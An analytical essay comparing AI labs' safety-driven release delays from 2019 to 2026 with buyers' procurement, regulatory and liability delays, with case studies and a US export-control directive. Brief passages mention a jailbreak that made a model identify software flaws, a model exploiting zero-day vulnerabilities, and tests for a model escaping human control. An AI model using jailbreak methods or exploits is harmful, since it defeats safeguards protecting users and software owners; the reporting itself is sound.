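# What slows AI deployment: lab safety decisions compared with procurement, regulation and liability

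## What counts as delay, and who can cause it

After a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a general-purpose AI model, both the developer and the buyer can delay the day when a nurse or a bank clerk uses it routinely at work. The developer may hold the model back because tests revealed a danger or because the safeguards are not ready. The buyer may spend months approving, contracting for and installing a system that is already on sale. People who argue about which side causes more delay often misunderstand each other because they measure it from different starting points and mean different things by "use".

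Release delay is the time between when a developer could have offered a model to customers and when it did. Adoption delay is the time between a system becoming available and an organisation using it in routine work. During both, a system must pass gates, which are decisions or reviews required before it moves to the next stage.

### From training to routine use

A model bound for a large organisation typically passes through these stages once training ends:

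| Stage | Who controls the gate | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's leadership, with its safety and security teams | Can our own staff use the model without a leak or an accident? |
| Release decision | The developer's executives, with test results from the safety team | Does the model have dangerous abilities, and do the safeguards match them? |
| General availability | The developer's executives and product staff | Which customers and countries get it, and is there enough computing capacity? |
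| Purchase | The buyer's budget holder and procurement office | Do we need this, from which supplier, at what price? |
| Security and legal review | The buyer's security, privacy, compliance and legal staff | Where does our data go, and who pays if the system causes harm? |
| Pilot (a trial of limited scope) | The head of the department that tries it | Does it work here, on our records, with our people? |
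| Production (routine use in real work) | The department, its IT staff and finally each user | Who connects it, trains people and watches for errors? |

The order is not fixed. Some hospitals run a pilot before they sign a contract, and in some fields a regulator requires its own review, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. An individual with a free account skips almost all of the lower half of the table and goes from general availability to use in minutes.

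Many large developers decide whether to release a model using a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A developer can also choose a limited release, which offers the model only to selected organisations or users, rather than general availability, which lets any ordinary customer use it. A model can therefore be in daily use at a few dozen firms while everyone else is still waiting for access.

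The last gate, which is easy to overlook, is whether professionals keep consulting a tool after their organisation buys it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) treats these as separate choices. A hospital can list a system as installed while its doctors ignore it, and a count of signed contracts would not show that.

Developers can also cause delay before there is a finished model to release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pre-training, the first large phase of training, would not start until at least January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, put the delay at six weeks or more and noted that no specific incident had prompted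 it. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in general release. The difference matters a lot to customers, because a pause on a finished model withholds something they could have had that day, while a pause before training delays the release only if the lost weeks are not made up later in the schedule. In either case the developer alone controls the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei kept the option of a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

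The term "AI safety" is confusing here because developers and their customers both use it for their own reviewers. A developer's safety team tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it might escape human control. A hospital's "AI safety" staff are usually security, compliance and legal officers. They check whether patient records leave the hospital, whether the tool works on its patients, and whether the contract contains an indemnity (a promise by one party to cover the other's legal losses). A statement such as "safety reviews held up the system by six months" could refer to either group, and the remedy would depend on which.

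### Measuring the delay that a gate causes

The length of a review is not the delay it causes. A better definition compares two dates:

*delay due to a gate = actual date of use − date of use had that gate been absent*

Everything else stays as it was. A gate is a binding constraint if its removal would bring the date of use forward.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A developer has a model ready on 1 March, but its safety team needs four more weeks, so the release slips to 29 March. A hospital takes ten months to negotiate a contract.

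If the hospital starts negotiating only when the model is on offer, it signs on 29 January of the next year, rather than on 1 January as it would have without the slip. The slip adds the full four weeks to the delay, and the contract adds ten months, since without it the hospital could have begun on 29 March.

Suppose instead that the hospital opened negotiations on the previous 1 January, for a contract that covers whichever model the supplier currently offers. It signs on 1 November. By then the model has been out for seven months, so the slip has not delayed the hospital. The slip also causes no delay if the hospital is buying a different product, such as another company's X-ray reader that does not run on this model.

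Real cases often fall in between. The hospital may negotiate in parallel but insist on testing the actual model for some weeks after release. It can then start using the model once both the contract talks and the testing are finished. A late release delays use only if it makes the testing end after the talks. Beyond that point, each further day of delay in the release delays use by a day.

This definition makes it hard to rank gates simply, for two reasons. First, the delays due to different gates do not add up to the total wait. If two parallel reviews end on the same day, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a delay of zero even though removing both would shorten the wait. Second, the delay due to a gate can be negative. Suppose the four-week slip produces test results that let the hospital finish its own work in nine months instead of ten. The hospital then signs on 29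 December, three days earlier than if the developer had released on time. Whether safety work ever saves more time than it takes is an empirical question, but the definition has to allow for it.

### Counting users as well as weeks

The example so far has one customer, but a developer that withholds a model withholds it from every customer at once, while a slow contract affects one organisation. Both delays can be measured in lost user-weeks, each meaning one person going without the system for one week.

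To continue with invented numbers, if a million people would use the new model as soon as it appears, a four-week slip loses four million user-weeks. The hospital has 2,000 staff who would use the model, and ten months is about 44 weeks, so its contracting delay loses 88,000 user-weeks. It takes about 45 such hospitals to match the slip. But other hospitals are slow to contract too. If a thousand hospitals of that size each take ten months, they lose 88 million user-weeks, 22 times the loss from the developer's slip. A million users is, if anything, a low figure for a major model, since Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

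The count should include only people who would have used the model during those four weeks. Staff whose employer was still negotiating a contract count only if the slip moved their own start date. People waiting for a new model usually still have the old one, so they lose the difference between the two, while staff at an organisation without any contract may have no model to use.

User-weeks also count a person who opens a chatbot once the same as a person who works with it all day, which can greatly distort the measure. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses an example from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so sparingly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

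### Three views of what sets the pace

One view is that safety work keeps useful AI from people who would benefit. This argument depends on how valuable the withheld AI is and how quickly people adopt what developers release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, cites ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months of launch as evidence of rapid diffusion. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of US employees report using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. If people adopt AI that fast, delaying a release delays its use by almost as long.

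Parts of this view have support even among those who run the labs. Ortutay reported that Amodei, while announcing his own delay, called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the technology's benefits. Cross (2026) reports in *CIOs Face Unpredictable AI Access as Zuckerberg Breaks From Amodei-Altman Alignment* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in September 2026 for independent evaluators without any slowdown in development. Still, the adoption figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They mostly count people who type into a chat window and face few barriers, and they don't measure what was lost through any particular release delay.

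Narayanan and Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view, that institutions set the pace. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (the decision of a person, team or firm to use one) and diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption rises). Each has its own speed limit, and they expect diffusion to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so the speed of development deserves less worry. If they are right, a few weeks' delay before a lab releases a model will rarely matter to anyone.

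Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slowness is about safety, but it concerns the safety demands of buyers and regulators. They describe "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" wherever mistakes have grave consequences. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had already spotted the problem. A hospital's trial on its own patients might catch an error like that, though a frontier lab's tests for weapons knowledge would not. Narayanan and Kapoor also find credible the worry that existing rules for high-risk AI amount to "runaway bureaucracy". That is a complaint about safety requirements, but it does not support the charge against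 the labs.

Their critics mostly attack the measurements. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects to their choice of relative measures, including the move from users to work hours, and adds that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. The Economic Index points out that AI, unlike electrification, runs on digital infrastructure that already exists, so there may be no factory to rebuild. That seems a fair point about chat assistants and coding tools, but a much weaker one about a hospital that has to change who reads a scan and who is responsible for the reading. Data on large firms fit this uneven picture. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), software and services, semiconductors, and technology hardware are the only groups where more than half of the firms reach the top two of five adoption scores, which indicate production-level or deeply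 embedded use.

The third view is that safety and speed are compatible, because careful developers earn trust and trust shortens the buyer's side of the process. Bengio and colleagues come close to this when they warn that misuse and malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption". Yu and Talwalkar's interviews show how trust affects individual professionals' use of AI. One participant in the legal field said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another complained that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a risk score. Participants in every field also said they warmed to the tools with experience, especially when their organisation supported them.

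These interviews do not show that a lab's release decisions produce such trust. The professionals worried about invented facts, opaque reasoning and their own liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Four more weeks of testing for biological-weapons risk would address none of these concerns. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its November delay, but shareholders' reactions do not show whether hospital procurement officers trust the company more. The trust argument is strongest where labs and their customers share concerns, such as protecting customer data.

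### The lags in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that coding assistants took one to four years from release to come into wide use among programmers. It adds that healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

For the coding figure they cite Liang, Yang and Myers (2023), *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, a January 2023 survey about what programmers like and dislike in these tools. It found, for example, that users of GitHub Copilot wrote a median of 30.5% of their code with its help, but it did not measure how long adoption took. The paper mentions widespread deployment as background in its opening lines. The sample could not have established it, because the researchers invited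 people who had forked, starred or watched the online project pages of Copilot and a rival tool, Tabnine. The survey is therefore not evidence for the estimate of one to four years, though that estimate may well be about right.

The healthcare figure is based on *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Goldfarb and Teodoridis. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the article is of little use for estimating how long hospitals take to adopt today's general-purpose models.

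Even if both figures are accurate, they can't be compared. The figure for coding assistants counts time from release, while the figure for healthcare counts from when a system performs well in research, which may be long before anyone offers it for sale. The healthcare figure therefore mixes release delay with adoption delay. It also combines three gates controlled by different people, without showing which one limits deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on whether such gaps will narrow quickly or persist, citing Narayanan and Kapoor for the slower expectation.

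### What records, surveys and interviews can prove

Dated records, such as release announcements, contract notices and regulators' decisions, are the best evidence of how long something took. They also show the order of events, but they cannot by themselves establish when use would have begun without the gate, which the definition of delay requires. For release delays, even the starting date is often missing, because developers seldom publish when a model was ready. The stated reason for a delay is also the developer's own account, and a developer may cite safety because it sounds better than a shortage of computing capacity.

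Surveys can show how common a practice or an opinion is if the sample resembles the population, which is hard to achieve. Liang and colleagues sent 10,530 invitations and received 410 responses, about 4%. They warn that their respondents were largely enthusiasts, that memory may have distorted the answers, and that estimates of frequency were subjective. They suggest that observing people at work would be more accurate. Company surveys about AI share these problems, and a manager may also call a pilot "deployment". Self-reports can also mislead about benefits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites work by the evaluation group METR in which perceived and measured productivity gains differed.

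Interviews can explain why doctors don't use a tool, which contract notices can't show, but a handful of interviews can't establish how often this happens. Yu and Talwalkar contacted 58 people and interviewed 16, only two of them from law. They found many of the 58 through collaborators or through articles those people had published about AI. This approach was unlikely to reach people who have never thought about AI, who may be the most common kind of non-user.

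Sponsorship biases all three kinds of evidence, usually through the choice of what to measure. Anthropic sells AI models, so it benefits if adoption looks fast. A firm that sells compliance software benefits if compliance looks like the obstacle. Either can create that impression without falsifying anything, by counting users but not hours of use, or by asking managers about only one barrier.

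## Release decisions at AI labs from 2019 to 2025

The public record of AI developers holding models back for safety before 2026 is short, and most of it concerns OpenAI. The first three cases, from 2019 to 2023, came before either OpenAI or Anthropic had published a safety framework. By 2024 both had one, which raised the question of whether the required reviews ever changed a launch date.

### How a release decision is made

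OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

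Each kind has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development as well. OpenAI first designated a model Critical in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

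A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.
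3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen and how well the safeguards prevent it. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model.
5. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

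The advisory group cannot overrule anyone. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and can reject its advice or decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive. In September 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with authority to delay a release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

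Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) state their criticism in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. This seems right as a description of the procedure, since everything before the fourth step is advice. But employees, as well as the board, provide some check on the chief executive. They can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so an executive who ignored it would have trouble hiding that from them.

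A danger outside the tracked categories doesn't trigger these steps. The framework's first version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in April 2025 and now handles through its usage policies. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Fortune (2025) that the framework was "another example of the technology sector's hubris".

The framework sets no minimum testing period, and several of its provisions limit delay. Staff start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding. They can reuse safeguards from earlier models, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. The advisory group is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must avoid meaningfully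 raising the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Its definition of systemic risk includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but it refers to the 2025 procedure for the details of release decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version of that procedure was coming. A day earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

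### Three long delays, 2019 to 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible page of text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the misuses OpenAI feared. OpenAI said it would discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it released the second version and announced a plan to release the rest in stages. It released the third in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the full version to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

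The staged release of GPT-2 is the clearest example of a release delay in the record, because the model was finished and OpenAI needed to do little more than upload it. But the reason for the delay changed over the nine months. In OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the stages as time for risk analysis and for the public to grow more suspicious of what it reads. They monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no significant action. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had released larger models, so the last weeks of the delay offered little protection, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

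Many researchers suspected from the start that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, with claims that media attention was OpenAI's only reason. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that others in the field had called the decision a smart precaution. Publicity could explain the February announcement, but it is a poor explanation for nine months of studies with four outside research institutions. Few people lost much from the delay, because GPT-2 was a research release with no product attached and the people waiting for it were mostly researchers and programmers.

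Anthropic's first delay affected a product that might have had a very large audience. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for Time magazine, that training ended in the summer and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT "some three months later". Anthropic offered Claude more widely on 14 March 2023, the date of its *Introducing Claude* (2023). The delay was six to nine months if it began in the summer, and up to a year if it began in the spring.

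On a podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He thought the world "gained a few months" from the decision to hold it back, and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result. Perrigo's dates fit that estimate, since they imply a delay of about three months if Claude's release would have set off the same race as ChatGPT's did.

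That argument no longer applied once ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, yet Anthropic took another 15 weeks to launch Claude. It spent some of that time on a closed trial with companies such as Notion and Quora. Computing capacity may have mattered as much. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had spent several months building the infrastructure to serve its models, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by beSpacific as *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. Anthropic had about 50 employees in 2022, so it seems plausible that this work delayed the launch for at least part of the winter. Even in March, organisations had to request access.

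OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by MoFo, a law firm that represents OpenAI. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI dates its preparations for release to early that month, just over seven months before the launch. It also writes that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, partly because it feared that a launch would push competitors into a race. It recruited forecasters to study that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

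It is hard to establish how much of the seven months between the end of GPT-4's initial training in August and its release in March was due to safety. During that time OpenAI was also training the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Without the instruction training, OpenAI would hardly have had a product to sell, so it could not have offered GPT-4 to customers in August. Seven months is therefore an upper limit on the release delay. Some of the public also used the model before March, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to a limited group on 7 February. Microsoft disclosed on GPT-4's launch day that the chatbot was already running on it.

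### Shorter tests and shorter delays, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that also handles speech and images, on 13 May 2024. Two months later The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that this was not the best way to do them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May. The safety review seems not to have delayed this release, because OpenAI fitted the tests to the launch date.

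OpenAI did delay one feature from the same launch, a new voice mode for ChatGPT. It had demonstrated the feature and planned to give it to a small group of paying users in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed another month. It said it wanted to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, but also the user experience and the infrastructure for serving millions of people in real time. The trial began on 30 July, and most paying users got the feature from 24 September. OpenAI had said in June that they would get it in the autumn, so the one-month delay may not have changed the date for anyone outside the first small group.

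Another complaint about haste came on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, instead of the months they had previously had. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length, which OpenAI released on 16 April. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. These explanations can both be true. Under the framework OpenAI published on 15 April, most testing is automated and deep dives are the exception, which the company explained by saying that it now releases better models more often. But automation only helps if testers already know what to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

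The last case before 2026 is also the clearest example of a delay for safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run on their own computers, in early summer 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it to later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He argued that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. The model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than the July schedule.

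There is some evidence that the stated reason for the second postponement was genuine. Under the framework, OpenAI's tests should match the access users will have, and users can retrain a downloadable model. With the release, OpenAI published a study in which its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and it still fell short of High. Competition is the obvious alternative explanation, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement. Nobody has published evidence that the two were connected.

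### Did safety work move release dates by more than weeks?

| Episode | Dates | Delay or testing time | Developer's reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb to 5 Nov 2019 | Delay of almost 9 months | Misuse, later also a test case for staged release | Publicity |
| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 to 14 Mar 2023 | Delay of 6 to 12 months | Fear of starting a race | Lack of computing capacity after November |
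| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 to 14 Mar 2023 | 7 months, including 6 of safety work | Safety research, fear of a race | The model was not yet a finished product |
| GPT-4o | Released 13 May 2024 | About a week of testing, no known delay | A week was enough | Launch before Google's conference |
| ChatGPT voice mode | Late June to 30 July 2024 | Delay of 1 month | Refusals, user experience, infrastructure | Infrastructure alone |
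| o3 | Released 16 Apr 2025 | Days of testing for some testers | Automated tests are faster | Competition |
| Open-weight model, first postponement | June to mid-July 2025 | Delay of at least 2 weeks | A research advance | None with evidence |
| Open-weight model, second postponement | Mid-July to 5 Aug 2025 | Delay of about 3 weeks | Additional safety tests | A competitor's release |

The cases from 2024 and 2025 support the claim that safety teams seldom moved a release date by more than weeks. The longest announced delay with a safety reason was a month, and OpenAI gave two other reasons for it. In the cases from 2019 to 2023, safety concerns contributed to gaps of half a year or more each time, but as far as anyone has disclosed, no safety team blocked a launch that the company's leaders wanted. Amodei made the decision about Claude as chief executive, and OpenAI presented its caution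 over GPT-2 and GPT-4 as company policy. The long delays happened when company leaders favoured them, which is consistent with the later framework, in which safety reviewers only advise.

Competition is probably the main reason the long delays stopped. Amodei told Perrigo that the 2022 decision was a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies that take risks do better in the market than those that hold back. A lab alone at the frontier could give the world a few extra months by waiting. After ChatGPT, several companies had comparable models, so a lab that waited would mostly lose customers to the others. Better tests and reusable safeguards must also have saved some time, but there is too little public information to separate their effect from that of competition.

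The evidence in this section comes from delays that somebody made public, so it probably understates how long safety work took. Outsiders can see a slip only if the company has announced a date. If a lab plans two weeks of safety tests from the start and launches on schedule, the tests may still have delayed the release, but outsiders see no slip. Anthropic described its decision to hold Claude back in an essay written after it had begun deploying the model. Leaks also skew the record toward cases of short testing, because employees who think testing was too short usually have more reason to contact a journalist than those who think it took too long.

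Models that a company never releases are also easy to miss. In March 2024 OpenAI showed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but limited it to a few partners because it feared misuse. A year later, OpenAI still had not released the tool more widely. That delay is at least as long as any in the table, and it is public only because OpenAI chose to show the tool. The board's interventions are even harder to trace. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

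## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the US government orders of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not be available to ordinary customers. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for every customer, and it stayed off until July. The dates for this case are more complete than for most earlier ones, because Anthropic disclosed when its own staff began to use the model.

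| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Limited release of Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | US directive; Anthropic shuts Fable 5 off for all customers | 108 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 127 |

Ordinary customers waited 63 days from 7 April because of Anthropic's own choices, and 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, because of the government's order. Outside organisations were using Mythos Preview by 7 April, so Anthropic could have sold it more widely from then on. Counting from February, when staff received the model, gives 105 days for Anthropic, but that overstates the release delay. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the February version was an early one and the company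 was still testing the model.

Those customers never got Mythos Preview. Fable 5 runs on a newer model, which Anthropic described at launch as comparable or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. The 63 days are therefore how long customers waited for comparable capability, and Anthropic may have spent some of that time making the model cheaper.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

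In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That skill can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start through a limited release called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

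The terms restricted the partners to cybersecurity work. A bank in the programme could scan its software with Mythos Preview but could not give the model to its analysts for ordinary work. General use was therefore still months away even for most of the organisations that had access.

According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to delay "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The card's assessment under that policy covers four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, harmful actions by the model itself, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low overall, though it was less confident about the research category than it had been for any earlier model. It discussed cyberattacks, the reason for the delay, in a separate part of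 the card.

The formal review before internal use took only 24 hours. Anthropic's staff waited while colleagues checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never arranged such a wait before. The nine-week delay was the company's own choice, as were the long delays from 2019 to 2023.

There is some evidence that unfinished safeguards were what delayed the release. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also accepted cruder safeguards to launch sooner, writing at launch that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards blocked too much. A longer delay might have meant fewer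 wrongly blocked requests.

### Computing capacity and publicity as rival explanations

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone in April. The best evidence is how it sold Fable 5 in June. Customers who paid by usage got full access on the first day, but most paid subscriptions included the model only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a guide for corporate buyers from the research firm Forrester, still listed Mythos Preview as the most expensive major model after Fable 5's launch. If that price reflected the cost of running the model, capacity would have been an even bigger problem in April.

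A shortage of capacity explains the limits on subscriptions better than it explains the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from nearly everyone. Anthropic could have sold the model at a high price to customers who pay by usage, much as it later sold Fable 5. It has not published the figures that would settle how much capacity mattered.

The other rival explanation is publicity, as it was for GPT-2. OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and days later OpenAI gave its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to a small group of vetted security teams. But OpenAI restricted only a version trained to refuse fewer security requests while the ordinary GPT-5.5 was on general sale, whereas Anthropic had no general version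 of Mythos Preview to sell.

Anthropic no doubt benefited from the attention, and a company can exaggerate a real danger. But publicity alone would not explain why it then moved so many staff to safeguards or gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model while competitors were selling theirs.

### A weaker commitment to pause

Anthropic had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, on the same day that its staff began using Mythos Preview. Earlier versions assigned each model a safety level with required protections and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. The new, third version weakened the commitment to pause while competitors continue, and relied more on recommendations for the whole industry and on published assessments of overall risk, including a Risk Report every three to six months.

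Within weeks of this change, which might have been expected to shorten delays, Anthropic was withholding its best model even though no rule required it to. In November it postponed training the next one. Written commitments therefore seem a poor guide to how long a lab will wait. Voluntary delays are also hard for customers to plan around, because a lab can end one at any time.

Critics soon argued that Anthropic had failed to follow even the new policy. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant extra risks. It published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the announcement.

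A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the risk discussion probably came too late. Some Glasswing partners, including companies whose software runs much of the internet, had already used the model for several weeks. If giving the 40 additional organisations access counted as public deployment, the post argues, there is no principled reason to exclude the earlier access. The post concedes that its argument about internal use is weaker. Staff had the model for 42 days before the discussion appeared, but the 30-day limit starts only when Anthropic "determines" that the model poses significant extra risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision.

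The criticism seems fair on early partner access, since the policy does not define a public deployment and Anthropic's apparent reading is hard to defend. But it has little bearing on the length of the delay, because Anthropic could have complied by publishing the required document a few weeks earlier. The post's author calls most of this nitpicking, but worries about what it reveals about Anthropic's ability to follow its own checklists.

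### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to Glasswing partners. The following Friday, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export control, the power to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order was separate from the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier.

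The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order was still the binding constraint on deployment, because nobody would have lost access without it.

The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's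 report.

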